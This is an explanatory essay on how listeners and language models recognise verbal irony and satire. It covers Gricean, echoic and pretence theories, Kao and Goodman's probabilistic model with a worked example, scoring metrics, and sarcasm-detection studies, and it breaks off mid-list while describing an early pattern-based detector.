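# Irony and satire comprehension as a test of a model's grasp of speaker intent

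## What irony and satire ask of a listener

Verbal irony is saying something one does not sincerely assert, usually to express an attitude, and expecting the listener to notice. Suppose a soprano and a tenor have just sung badly, and she says to him, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." If both know how the evening went, he will probably take the remark as irony. The line comes from *Neural evidence that utterance-processing entails mentalizing*, a brain-imaging study that used 18 such sentences, each literal or ironic depending on the story around it. The words alone don't show that the remark is ironic, so the tenor has to rely on something else. Psychologists, linguists and, more recently, computer scientists have tried to find out what that is.

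### One sentence, four readings

The soprano's six words have at least four possible explanations. If she and the tenor sang well, she may simply be saying so. If they sang badly but she couldn't hear it over the orchestra, she is sincere but wrong. If she knows it went badly, but the tenor heard little beyond his own voice and is anxious about it, and she wants to spare him a sleepless night, she is lying, however kindly. She is likely to be ironic only if they both know it went badly and she is counting on that.

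| Reading | What the soprano believes | What she wants the tenor to believe | Does she want him to notice that she is being untruthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and true | They sang well | They sang well | She is not being untruthful |
| Mistaken | They sang well (they did not) | They sang well | She is not being untruthful |
| Lie | They sang badly | They sang well | No |
| Verbal irony | They sang badly | That she thinks they sang badly, and has a certain attitude to it | Yes |

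"Untruthful" here means that the speaker believes what she says is false. The word also appears in the traditional definition of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) breaks into four conditions: the liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it true. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. By this definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. Irony also depends on what the speaker believes, so the soprano's remark was still ironic even if the critics turn out to have loved the evening.

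The last column alone is not enough to identify irony. An actor speaks untrue lines without wanting anyone to believe them. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" may expect him to understand only that the visit is inconvenient. Neither is lying or being ironic. An ironist also wants the listener to work out her attitude from the remark, and Nakassis and Snedeker (2002) use this to distinguish irony from deception.

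An ironic tone does not establish what a speaker intends either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man, Yin, who has no girlfriend but wants people to think he does. His friend Bolin already suspects a secret romance and asks about it. Yin replies ironically, "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend," hoping Bolin will take this as a confession. On the traditional definition, the reply is a lie because Yin wants Bolin to believe its literal meaning.

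### Sarcasm, satire and parody

Sarcasm is verbal irony that criticises or mocks someone. The soprano's remark is sarcastic if she aims it at the tenor, who came in late twice, but perhaps not if she is only being rueful about them both. After a triumph, she might say "Well, that was a disaster" as ironic praise, which mocks nobody. Many datasets for training and testing computers label all verbal irony "sarcasm", so a score for "sarcasm detection" often covers both sarcasm and irony that mocks nobody.

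Satire is a longer work that imitates a sincere form, such as a news report, to ridicule its target. A satirist at the same opera might write an apparently serious review, praising the management for a production so moving that half the audience had moved to the car park by the interval. Parody imitates a particular work, author or style for comic effect. The two overlap, since a satirist often parodies a form to ridicule a target, but a parody of Wagner may not be meant to criticise Wagner or anyone else. Readers of satire also have less context than the tenor, who was on stage with the soprano when she made her remark. They may not know the opera house, the production or the writer, and they have no face or tone of voice to go by.

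People also use "irony" for events. If a soprano cancels a month of engagements to save her voice for one night and then loses it in the first act, the outcome is ironic because it is contrary to expectation. This situational irony falls outside the subject here because there is no speaker whose intention a listener could recognise or miss. Speakers who are ironic for their own amusement are a harder case for the definition. Mr Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice* enjoys having his wife take his remarks at face value. Literary critics count this as irony, but it is of little use as a test of understanding, since a listener who misses it has done what the speaker hoped.

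### Grice on what a speaker means

Irony tests interest people who study minds because of an older idea about meaning in general. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) began with the fact that spots can "mean" measles although nobody means anything by them. He then asked what must be true of a person for her to mean something by what she does.

Wanting to produce a belief is not enough. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but he has not told the detective anything, and his plan depends on the detective not seeing it. So the speaker must also want her audience to recognise what she is trying to do. Even that falls short. Grice compared two ways of letting Mr X know that another man has been too familiar with his wife. A photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene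 would do so only if he took the person who drew it to be informing him of something, and not to be doodling. Grice counted only the drawing as a case of meaning something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* lays out the resulting analysis for assertions. A speaker means that something is so if she intends:

1. that her audience come to believe it;
2. that her audience recognise this intention;
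3. that this recognition be the audience's reason for believing it.

The lying soprano meets all three conditions. She wants the tenor to believe that the evening went well, she wants him to see that she is telling him so, and she relies on him to take her word for it. She hides the fact that she does not believe it herself.

The ironic soprano is a more awkward case. She doesn't mean her sentence literally, and she can't just be telling the tenor that they sang badly, because he already knows that. (Critics of Grice have made a similar point about exams. A student who answers that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 means what she says, but the teacher acquires no new belief about the date.) The tenor may not know how she feels about the performance, such as whether she is amused or furious with the conductor. Her words taken literally suggest the wrong attitude. To work out the right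 one, he apparently has to recognise that she wants him to, which is why irony looks like such a good test of whether a listener grasps intentions.

Grice's account covers actions as well as beliefs. To get an avaricious man out of a room, one could throw a pound note out of the window or point at the door. Both might work, but only pointing means "leave", because only pointing is supposed to work by making the man recognise what is wanted of him. Speaker intent here means what a speaker wants the listener to believe, feel or do, and wants the listener to recognise. Hopes that the speaker keeps to herself don't count, so if the soprano also hopes that her joke will get the tenor to buy her a drink, that is not part of what she meant. Intent can differ from the literal meaning of a sentence even in ordinary, unironic talk. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" usually wants the salt, so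 a listener who answers "yes" and sits still has missed the speaker's intent despite understanding the sentence.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others. They classify the beliefs by how many people's beliefs are nested in them. If a soprano believes that she and the tenor sang badly, she has a first-order belief, which is a belief about the world. If she thinks the tenor knows they sang badly, she has a second-order belief, which is a belief about someone else's belief.

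Each step narrows down the four readings. If the tenor knows just that the performance was bad, he can rule out only that the remark is true. If he also works out that the soprano believes it was bad, he can rule out an honest mistake. She could still be lying or being ironic, since she disbelieves her own words in either case. To tell these apart, he can consider what she thinks he knows. If she thinks he doesn't know how it went, she may well be hoping he will believe her, but if she thinks he knows, she can hardly expect to fool him, and irony becomes the better guess.

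An ironic joke differs from a prosocial lie in shared knowledge, meaning what the speaker and listener both know and know each other to know. *How children tell a prosocial lie from an ironic joke* (Aguert, 2023) describes an experiment based on this difference, using stories in which either the speaker alone or both people knew that a remark was untrue.

Speakers can misjudge what knowledge they share with a listener. If the soprano wrongly assumes that the tenor heard how badly they sang, he takes her ironic praise as sincere. If she lies to comfort him, not realizing that he heard every wrong note, he may mistake the lie for irony and laugh. A listener with a good grasp of second-order beliefs could avoid this second error by noticing that she does not know what he heard.

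Listeners do not necessarily go through these steps. Nakassis and Snedeker accept that a model of irony involves second-order mental states, but they warn against treating that description as a theory of how people comprehend ironic remarks. A person may catch a ball without solving the equations that describe its flight, and a listener or a machine might likewise recognize irony by a simpler route.

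### How researchers test language models

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and it produces language by making such predictions. During training, a program gives the system a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word or part of a word with the actual one, and adjusts the system's internal numbers to make a better guess more likely. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out requests. Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026) stress in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind* that models learn from language data without social embodiment. Whatever a model can do with the soprano's remark, it learned from such data rather than from being with people in situations like hers.

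The most common test is labelling. Researchers give the model a text, such as a social media post or a headline, and the model answers "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic". This makes it practical to test thousands of items, but the results depend on who decides which answers are right. *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2025) compared labels from the speakers themselves with labels from observers. Generative models, which write text, scored better against the speakers' labels than against the observers'. Encoder-only models, which turn a text into numbers for a classifier to sort, did not show that pattern. The models also did worse on remarks that observers disagreed about. If the test is meant to measure a model's grasp of intent, the speaker's own label is the natural standard, although a speaker can intend sarcasm that no reasonable reader would catch.

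Researchers can also end a short story with a remark and have the model rate how ironic the remark is, for instance from one to seven. They can then compare ratings across matched stories, which are versions of one story that keep the remark the same but change one feature of the situation, such as how well the singers sang or what one of them knew. Any shift in the rating must come from that feature, not from the wording of the remark. Researchers have run such an experiment on language models with the singers' story.

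Finally, researchers can ask the model to explain why the speaker made the remark. Babarczy and colleagues asked questions of this general type, about characters' beliefs, intentions and emotions, in a version of the Strange Stories, short tales that psychologists had long used with people. An explanation can reveal that the model reached a right answer for a wrong reason. But explanations are harder to mark, and a model that has read many explanations of sarcasm may produce a fluent one without having used it to reach its answer.

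### Hits, false alarms and scores

When a detector, human or machine, calls an ironic remark ironic, that is a hit. When it calls one sincere, that is a miss. A false alarm is a sincere remark, a lie or an accidental mismatch that the detector calls ironic. Accuracy is the share of all remarks that the detector gets right. It misleads when irony is rare, so many researchers report F1 instead, which leaves out the non-ironic remarks that the detector correctly passed over:

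F1 = (2 × hits) / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 runs from 0 to 1. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the detector's "ironic" answers that are right) and recall (the share of ironic remarks that it finds). Take 1,000 remarks, of which 100 are ironic, and three imaginary detectors:

| Detector | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers "ironic" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
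| Always answers "ironic" | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.18 |
| Finds most of the irony | 80 | 90 | 89% | 0.59 |

The detector that never finds irony has the highest accuracy. F1 ranks the detectors more sensibly, but it also depends on the mix of remarks. With 100 ironic and 100 sincere remarks, the detector that always answers "ironic" gets an F1 of 0.67 without distinguishing between them. Some researchers therefore compute F1 separately for the ironic remarks and the rest, then average the two, which gives this detector 0.33.

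No scoring formula can make up for a test that leaves out the difficult cases. A detector that calls every plainly untrue remark ironic would get a perfect score on 50 sincere, true remarks and 50 plainly untrue, ironic ones. That test could not distinguish it from a detector that understood the soprano example. If half of each group were replaced with mistakes and lies, so that each of the four readings had 25 remarks, the detector would still get the true and ironic remarks right, but it would call every mistake and every lie ironic. Its accuracy and F1 would both fall to one half.

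### The question and three views

On one view, failures with irony and satire may reveal a wider weakness in how language models work out speaker intent, one that would also affect how they follow instructions and detect lies. Understanding irony, on this view, requires a listener to work out what the speaker believes and what she wants the listener to recognise. A rival view is that a listener need only notice a clash between the literal meaning of the words and what the context shows to be true, and so can get irony right or wrong without considering the speaker's mind. Others attribute missed irony to missing background knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how the evening went, or what a superb performance sounds like, will miss the soprano's joke however well he reads other people.

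## The view that irony must be understood by reading the speaker's mind

Supporters of this view draw on several accounts of what an ironic speaker is doing. The accounts differ on many points, but in each the listener has to work out something about the speaker's mind before understanding her.

### Grice and the open falsehood

Grice set out his account of irony in lectures in 1967, ten years after *Meaning*. He proposed that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, and he listed rules, or "maxims", that a cooperative speaker follows. One of them, the maxim of quality, forbids saying what one believes to be false. An ironist breaks this maxim openly, unlike a liar, who tries to hide the breach. In Grice's example, a man whose close friend has betrayed his secrets to a business rival says "X is a fine friend" to someone who knows about the betrayal. The listener can see that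 the man doesn't believe this and isn't hiding the fact. If the man is still cooperating, he must mean something else, most obviously the opposite. Grice called a meaning reached this way a conversational implicature.

By the same reasoning, the tenor concludes that the soprano's "superb performance" means that they sang badly.

Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, repeat the linguist Deirdre Wilson's objection that Grice does not explain in detail how a listener gets from the broken maxim to the right implicature, or why it is ever rational to say the opposite of the truth. For example, a singer who ironically praises a bad performance to the tenor could have said "We sang badly," which would have been shorter and safer. The tenor would have learned nothing new either way.

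Grice later found another difficulty with his account. Two people walk past a car with a broken window, and one of them says, "Look, that car has all its windows intact." When his companion looks baffled, he explains that he was ironically drawing attention to the broken one. His remark was openly false and both of them could see the window, yet it is hard to accept the remark as irony. Grice concluded that an ironic remark has to express a judgement or feeling, such as contempt. That seems right, but it is an addition to his theory that doesn't follow from the maxims, whereas later theorists started with the feeling.

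### Echoing a thought

A speaker uses the sentence "The tenor is late" to report on the tenor, but only mentions it when saying that it has four words. Sperber and Wilson's *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (1981) bases its theory of irony on this difference. When the soprano calls the performance superb, she mentions, rather than asserts, a thought that somebody had, or might have had, to show how little she thinks of it. Sperber's later summary in *Verbal Irony* (1984) describes ironic remarks as implicit echoes that convey a derogatory attitude to the meaning echoed. They are implicit because the speaker doesn't say whose thought it is or that she despises it.

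Suppose the tenor had said in the wings, "Tonight we'll give a superb performance." Her remark afterwards mockingly echoes his forecast. This gives her a reason to say the opposite of what she thinks, since she can't ridicule a thought without bringing it up. The remark may also tell the tenor something new, because he knew that they had sung badly but may not have known that she found his confidence absurd.

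The theory also explains Grice's car example. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, point out that irony fails if nobody held the thought it echoes, and nobody had claimed or hoped that the car's windows were intact. The same sentence would be rather funny if the companion had just boasted that a car could stand in that street for a month without a scratch.

Understanding an echo takes a lot of mind-reading. The tenor has to attribute a thought to someone, usually not the soprano, and then work out her attitude towards it. He might conclude, for example, that she finds another person's thought ridiculous. Because the theory specifies both steps, psychologists could test it on people who have trouble working out what one person thinks of another's thoughts, as Francesca Happé did with autistic people in 1993.

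The main objection is that there is often no earlier remark to echo. The soprano's joke would have worked even if the tenor had said nothing in the wings. Two critics, Seto and Hamamoto, gave many examples in which it is unclear who or what the speaker could be echoing. Sperber and Wilson replied that irony is still necessarily echoic, because they use "echo" in a technical sense that covers unspoken thoughts and shared hopes or norms as well as utterances. Singers ought to sing well and audiences hope they will, so a speaker can always echo that norm or hope after a bad performance.

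This reply makes the theory harder to refute, because if irony can echo any hope or norm, it is hard to think of an ironic remark that would count against it. But the reply also yields a testable prediction. Ironic praise after a failure, such as "superb", is more common than ironic blame after a success. Sperber and Wilson can explain this because people generally hope for success but don't generally expect disasters. "Well, that was a disaster" should therefore work after a triumph only if someone had feared a disaster, whereas "superb" should work after any failure.

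### Playing a part

*On the pretense theory of irony* (1984), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig, replied to the echoic theory. On their account, an ironist pretends to be someone with poor judgment speaking to an uninitiated audience. She intends her real listener to see through the pretence and recognize her attitude toward the character, that audience and what the character says. The soprano is playing a vain singer who noticed nothing wrong, perhaps in front of admirers who noticed nothing either. Clark and Gerrig took the idea partly from Grice, who had remarked that being ironic involves pretending, and partly from the lexicographer H. W. Fowler, who wrote that irony has a double audience, one part that understands and another that doesn't.

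A liar also pretends, but hopes nobody will notice. The soprano says the opposite of what she thinks for much the same reason an impressionist does, which is that an opinion can sound most foolish when a fool expresses it.

Clark and Gerrig thought that their theory handled long ironic works better. In *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food. It is hard to say whose thought he would be echoing for page after page, and easier to say that he is pretending to be a heartless economic reformer. Sperber answered that they had misrepresented his theory, and that pretence might plausibly describe parody but could not account for many types and properties of irony proper. If he is right, a reader might need one skill to understand the soprano's remark and another to understand satire, which nearly always imitates something.

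Pretence alone doesn't make a remark ironic. The man beside the car could have been pretending to be someone who can't see broken windows, and his remark would still not be ironic. The theory could also require the character to resemble somebody whose opinion deserves mockery, but that reintroduces the idea of echo. In *Écho et feintise* (2008), the philosopher Gregory Currie defends a different version, in which the ironist pretends to adopt a perspective that is defective in some way. She doesn't need to play a particular person or imagine a gullible crowd, so this version avoids some questions about who these people are. It is less clear that it excludes the man by the car, since someone who can't see a broken window also has a defective perspective. Some theorists now treat echo and pretence as separate mechanisms and look for ways to combine them.

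### What the theories predict

Two variations on the singers' story help compare the theories. In one, the tenor predicts a superb performance before the show begins. In the other, the soprano knows that they sang badly, but the tenor does not.

| Theory | Someone makes an earlier remark that the speaker can echo | Speaker and listener no longer share the knowledge that the words are false |
|---|---|---|
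| Grice | No difference, since the words are as openly false as before | Irony fails, because the listener sees no broken maxim |
| Echo | Irony is easier to recognise, above all when it praises by apparent blame | Irony fails, unless something else, such as her tone, reveals her scorn |
| Pretence | It may help by showing whom the speaker is playing, but irony doesn't need it | The listener joins the uninitiated audience and believes her |

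An earlier remark that the speaker can echo is more useful for telling the theories apart. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber tested its effect in 1984 with short anecdotes, and readers were more likely to see irony when the anecdote contained something for the final remark to echo. Grice's account gives no reason to expect this result. Clark and Gerrig could accept it, because an earlier remark, such as a forecast, shows the listener what kind of foolish person the speaker is pretending to be.

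All three theories predict that irony fails without shared knowledge. The rival view, that a listener just compares the words with the facts, predicts the same if removing the shared knowledge also removes the listener's knowledge of the facts. A fairer test gives the person judging the remark all the facts and changes only what the characters know about each other. Suppose the soprano thinks the tenor has no idea how badly they sang. Her words contradict the facts just as much as before, but on all three theories she is no longer inviting him to see through them, so a reader of the story should suspect a lie. Researchers have since made both changes in stories for language models.

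### Kao and Goodman's model

Grice, Sperber and Wilson, and Clark and Gerrig describe the listener's reasoning in words, while Kao and Goodman wrote it as a set of equations about remarks on the weather. Their three-part model is a Rational Speech Act model, in which a listener reasons about a speaker who is herself reasoning about a listener.

1. **The literal listener** believes whatever he hears. If the speaker says "The weather is terrible", he concludes that it is terrible, and that she feels as people usually feel about terrible weather.
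2. **The speaker** knows the state of the weather, *s*, and her own feelings about it, *A*. She also has a goal, *q*, which is the topic that she wants to inform the literal listener about. It can be the weather itself, whether she is pleased or displeased (psychologists call this valence), or how strongly she feels (arousal). The usefulness, or utility, of a remark *u* is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener, after hearing it, gives to the truth about *q*. The speaker favours useful remarks, choosing each with a probability proportional to e^(λ × utility), where a higher λ means that she picks the best one more reliably.
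3. **The pragmatic listener** stands for a real person in a conversation. He hears the remark and works backwards to what the speaker probably had in mind. He doesn't know her goal, so he considers every possible one:

P(*s*, *A* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × P(*A* | *s*) × Σ P(*q*) × S(*u* | *s*, *A*, *q*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and Σ adds the results for all the goals. P(*s*) is the prior, or how likely the listener thought each kind of weather was before anyone spoke. P(*A* | *s*) is how likely people are to have certain feelings about that weather, and S is the probability that the speaker would choose those words.

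Irony comes from the second step, in which the speaker wants the literal listener to be right about her chosen topic and doesn't care what else he gets wrong. If she wants to convey only how strongly she feels, she can call a blizzard "amazing". A literal listener will be wrong about the weather but right that she has strong feelings. The pragmatic listener, who can see the snow, can work out what she means to convey.

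### A worked example

A smaller version of the model, without the valence goal, is easy to calculate by hand. Two friends are looking out at a storm. The listener gives a prior probability of 0.80 to the weather being terrible, 0.19 to ordinary, and 0.01 to amazing, because his friend might love storms. People have strong feelings about terrible and amazing weather, but not about ordinary weather. The speaker is equally likely to want to convey the state of the weather or the strength of her feeling. If several words serve her goal, she is equally likely to choose any of them.

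She says "amazing". How likely was she to say that in each kind of weather?

If the weather is terrible and a speaker wants to convey what it is like, she has to say "terrible". If she wants to convey how strongly she feels, "terrible" and "amazing" work equally well, so she says "amazing" half the time. If the two goals are equally likely, her overall chance of saying "amazing" is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

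If the weather is ordinary, "amazing" would mislead a literal listener about both the state and her feelings. She never says it.

If the weather is amazing, she always says so when she wants to convey the state, and half the time when she wants to convey strength. Each goal has a probability of 0.5, so her chance of saying the weather is amazing is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The listener multiplies each chance by the prior and divides by the total, 0.2075:

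| Weather | Prior | Chance that she says "amazing" | Prior × chance | Probability after he hears "amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.2000 | 96% |
| Ordinary | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Amazing | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.0075 | 4% |

So he is about 96% sure that she thinks the weather is terrible, although she said the opposite. He can also infer her goal from the same numbers. Cases in which she wanted to convey the strength of her feeling contribute 0.2025 of the total 0.2075, so he can be about 98% sure that this was her goal. He infers the state and the goal together, and neither alone would explain the remark.

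The model captures the loss of shared knowledge through the listener's priors. If she is phoning from a city he knows nothing about, and he gives the three states equal priors, the probability of "terrible" falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or 25%, and he will probably take her at her word. In general, he favours the ironic reading only when he already thought terrible weather more than three times as likely as amazing weather.

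If instead he goes back to the window but believes that she could only want to convey the state of the weather, the figure drops to 0%. A speaker with that goal never says "amazing" in terrible weather, so he has to conclude that she adores storms. Letting her convey whether she is pleased or displeased would not help, since "amazing" does not convey displeasure. Kao and Goodman found the same in simulations with five kinds of weather. When the only feeling in the model was valence, the pragmatic listener took "The weather is terrible" literally even in lovely weather. Once they added arousal, he took it to mean that the weather was probably amazing. In the same lovely weather he took "The weather is ok" to mean that it was neutral, so he was still using her words as well as what he saw.

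### How well the model fits people

To estimate the priors, Kao and Goodman showed 49 people nine pictures of weather, from sunshine to snow. The participants judged how someone called Ann would rate the weather in each view from her window, and how likely she was to feel each of seven emotions. In a second experiment, 59 people saw the same pictures and learned that Ann, looking out of the window with a friend, had called the weather "terrible", "bad", "ok", "good" or "amazing". They rated how ironic she was being, how she would really rate the weather, and how she felt.

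Kao and Goodman compared the answers with the full model and with simpler versions of it. The figures are correlations with the participants' judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Version | Ann's view of the weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Ann's words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ignores her words and uses only the picture | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Reasons about her goals, with valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
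| Reasons about her goals, with valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Highest score that noise in the data allows (estimate) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The valence result is the best evidence for the model. When Ann makes an ironic remark, a listener most needs to judge correctly whether she is pleased or displeased, and the full model does this about as well as possible. The version without arousal does worse on valence than one that ignores Ann's words, presumably because it too often interprets positive words as expressing positive feelings.

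The result for the weather is less impressive. A listener who never heard Ann speak would score 0.79, and reasoning about her goals raises this only to 0.86. Kao and Goodman also fitted the model's free parameters, λ and the probabilities of the three goals, to the same experiment they used to judge it. This probably didn't inflate the fit much, since there were so few parameters and 45 combinations of picture and remark, but a test on new remarks would have been stronger.

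The experiment's results are hard for the echoic theory to explain. Participants gave "The weather is terrible" an average irony rating of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the picture was sunny. Nobody in the story had forecast rain, and people don't generally hope for it, so by Sperber and Wilson's reasoning the remark should have failed as irony. Perhaps the participants imagined a gloomy forecast. Or perhaps they used the irony slider because it was in front of them and they had no other way to make sense of Ann's remark. Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model does not account for the intuitions behind either echo or pretence.

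The model also leaves out part of the mind-reading view. Its speaker always knows the weather and always wants to inform, so she can't be mistaken or lie. The pragmatic listener doesn't consider what she thinks *he* knows, so he could mistake a comforting lie for irony, like the tenor who heard every wrong note. Kao and Goodman avoided this problem in their experiment by putting Ann and her friend at the same window. Their model therefore supports the claim that listeners reason about a speaker's goals, but it doesn't test whether they reason about second-order beliefs.

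### Irony without a motive

A model of this kind needs a list of the feelings a speaker might want to convey, and a list that suits talk about the weather may not suit talk about a colleague. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)^2*, tried to do without one. In their model, the listener considers several rhetorical strategies the speaker might be using, such as literal speech, irony and hyperbole, without asking why she is being ironic. Each strategy has a rule that links words to meanings, so "The weather is amazing" fits terrible weather under irony and merely good weather under hyperbole. The listener interprets the remark under each strategy and averages the results, giving more weight to the strategies that seem more likely.

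On Kao and Goodman's weather data, the new model's probabilities differed from people's by 0.1229 on average, against 0.1278 for the older model. This improvement is very small, and the new model was given more information. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues trained a small neural network on part of the data to learn the rules, and they took the likelihood of irony in each case from the participants' own ratings. Those ratings supplied much of what a listener has to work out. On a set of remarks about prices, such as "The electric kettle costs 1001 dollars", they weighted the strategies equally instead, and the older model did slightly better (0.0436 against 0.0467).

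Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also combined the method with language models. In one of their stories, a teacher tells the principal about a new pupil who did poorly in her entrance examination, saying, "This one is really sharp." Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, gave a probability of 0.99 to the answer that the teacher meant the pupil was smart. Over 25 ironic stories, the model on its own gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.48. When the researchers had it first estimate whether the speaker was being ironic, and then what the speaker meant if so, the average rose above 0.8.

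On 25 stories in which the speaker meant what she said, however, the version of the method that did best overall lowered the probability of the correct meaning from 0.95 to 0.77. The language model overestimated the chance of irony in these stories, giving literal speech a probability of only 0.55. Over both kinds of story, the method still raised the average probability of the correct meaning from 0.73 to 0.85.

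Reasoning about a speaker may have contributed little to this improvement. The best score, 0.85, came from a listener that only applied the most likely strategy. Adding reasoning about a speaker changed the score to 0.84, which fell to 0.51 when the researchers made every meaning equally probable instead of weighting meanings by how likely they were in the situation. They attribute this weak performance to the alternative remarks that the method needs for comparison, which a second language model supplied. These were mostly plain statements of the truth, such as "Her scores were well below average", and there were so many ways to say the same thing that the listener could infer little from John's choice of words. Better alternatives might make reasoning about the speaker more useful. The current result supports modelling irony as a strategy, but provides little evidence for modelling the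 speaker's mind.

### Why use irony to test machines

Holders of this view value irony as a test because a system that could only decode sentences would misread ironic remarks. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, a 2025 study of how people's brains respond to irony from an AI, gives the example of someone telling a late arrival, "You are always so punctual!" We assume that the speaker is being ironic rather than making a factual error, and the study treats this assumption as a basic step of theory of mind. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues think mistakes like the one about John suggest that language models do not fully model a speaker's communicative goal.

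Both inferences depend on there being no easier way to the right answer, but there may well be one for labelling remarks as ironic. Kao and Goodman could predict their participants' irony ratings from whether Ann's words were positive or negative, whether the weather was good or bad, and how the two combined. This formula, which contains nothing about Ann's mind, accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. The gap between Ann's apparent feelings and those the full model inferred accounted for about 74% (a correlation of 0.86). The comparison is biased towards the formula, since its weights were fitted to the same ratings, but it shows that a detector could label irony very well without considering the speaker at all.

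Asking what the speaker meant is more demanding, and several researchers ask this in their tests. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022), by Jennifer Hu and colleagues, presents a story containing an ironic statement and asks what the character wants to convey. John's remark about the pupil comes from this set. The wrong answers include the literal meaning and one that only shares a word with the remark (the pencils need sharpening). Hu and colleagues chose irony partly because psychologists have long thought that it relies on social reasoning and taking another person's perspective, and they cite Kao and Goodman's modelling in support.

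*Doing Things with Words* (2025) examines how a listener responds to a remark that may or may not be literal. It describes 200 simulated encounters, each ending with such a remark, between two characters who each have some private memories and share some knowledge. The researchers varied what each character knew, as in a false-belief task, which tests whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who is wrong about the facts. A suitable response from the listener should then depend on working out what the speaker believes. The ironic remarks include hyperbole and rhetorical questions as well as sarcasm, so a total score would cover more than irony in the sense used here.

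A model can also answer wrongly because, for instance, it lost track of the story, in which case its failure is not evidence about its grasp of other minds. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), which includes irony among its tasks, therefore begins with tests of basic comprehension. If a model passes those tests and still takes John's remark as praise, it is more plausible that it missed John's intention.

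## The view that noticing a clash between words and facts is enough

On this second view, noticing a clash between words and facts is enough to recognise irony. The tenor knows that he and the soprano sang badly, so when she calls the performance superb, he can tell that her words don't fit what he heard without considering what she believes or wants. The formula that predicted Kao and Goodman's irony ratings from only Ann's words and the weather shows how well such a comparison can work.

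### Rejecting the literal meaning

People often infer more than the literal meaning of a remark without much thought about the speaker. Kissine (2016), in *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control*, gives the example of someone who is offered coffee and a croissant and replies, "I have already had breakfast." The listener knows that people who have eaten breakfast seldom want another, so he concludes that she doesn't want the croissant. Similarly, "It is cold in here" can give a listener a reason to close the window even if he never wonders why the speaker mentioned it.

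Kissine explains this by separating the goal of an interpretation from the process that reaches it. A listener may want only the meaning that is most relevant to him, and stop as soon as he has one. He may also rule out meanings that don't fit the speaker's point of view. Or he may try to recover exactly what she wanted to communicate, which requires second-order beliefs. Kissine thinks that competent adults often settle for the least demanding goal that is sufficient.

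An experimenter can accidentally design an irony test that participants can pass just by ruling out the literal reading. Kissine discusses two studies in which autistic participants told ironic remarks from literal ones, although he expected people without second-order theory of mind to fail. The ironic remarks clashed with the story and were spoken in a marked tone of voice. Participants could answer only "ironic" or "literal", so anyone who rejected "literal" had to choose "ironic".

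Outside such tasks, Kissine does not think that noticing a clash is enough. To understand "This is the best movie I ever saw" as irony, he argues, a listener must assume that the speaker hated the film and thinks this is obvious to them both. He also distinguishes between taking an ironic remark literally and recognizing the irony without working out what the speaker means. Noticing a clash prevents the first error but not the second, since the listener may still not know whether the speaker is amused or furious. The view is therefore more plausible as an account of how people label irony than of how they understand it.

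The linguist Rachel Giora's graded salience hypothesis gives the view some further support. A word's salient meanings are its frequent, familiar, conventional or typical ones. According to Giora, these always come to mind, and before less salient ones, whatever the speaker intends. Context can help activate another meaning but can't block the salient one. Kissine cites an experiment by Peleg, Giora and Fein with the sentences "The gardener dug a hole. The bulb was inserted." Readers activated the meaning "light bulb" even though the first sentence is about gardening.

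If Giora is right, the tenor can't help thinking of praise when he hears "superb", so he always has a literal meaning to compare with the facts. He may not need the comparison for a phrase that people mostly use ironically, such as "Yeah, right", because its ironic meaning is the familiar one. But the hypothesis concerns which meanings become active and in what order, not how a listener chooses between them. The tenor could still choose by thinking about the speaker.

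### Patterns and word lists

Computer scientists have built many detectors that have no model of a speaker. The early ones are obsolete, but they are simple enough to show what a program can do without such a model.

Tsur, Davidov and Rappoport (2010), in *ICWSM — A Great Catchy Name*, presented an algorithm for finding sarcastic sentences in Amazon reviews. The same three researchers applied it to Twitter as well in *Semi-Supervised Recognition of Sarcastic Sentences in Twitter and Amazon* (Davidov, Tsur and Rappoport, 2010). For the reviews, it works as follows:

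1. People rate some sentences from 1 (clearly not sarcastic) to 5 (clearly sarcastic). The researchers began with 80 sarcastic and 505 other sentences. They searched the web for these and gave the sentences found near them similar ratings, which raised the numbers to 471 and 5,020.
2. The program turns sentences into patterns by keeping common words and replacing rarer ones with blanks. "Garmin apparently does not care much about product quality or customer support" yields, among others, "[company] ___ does not ___ much".
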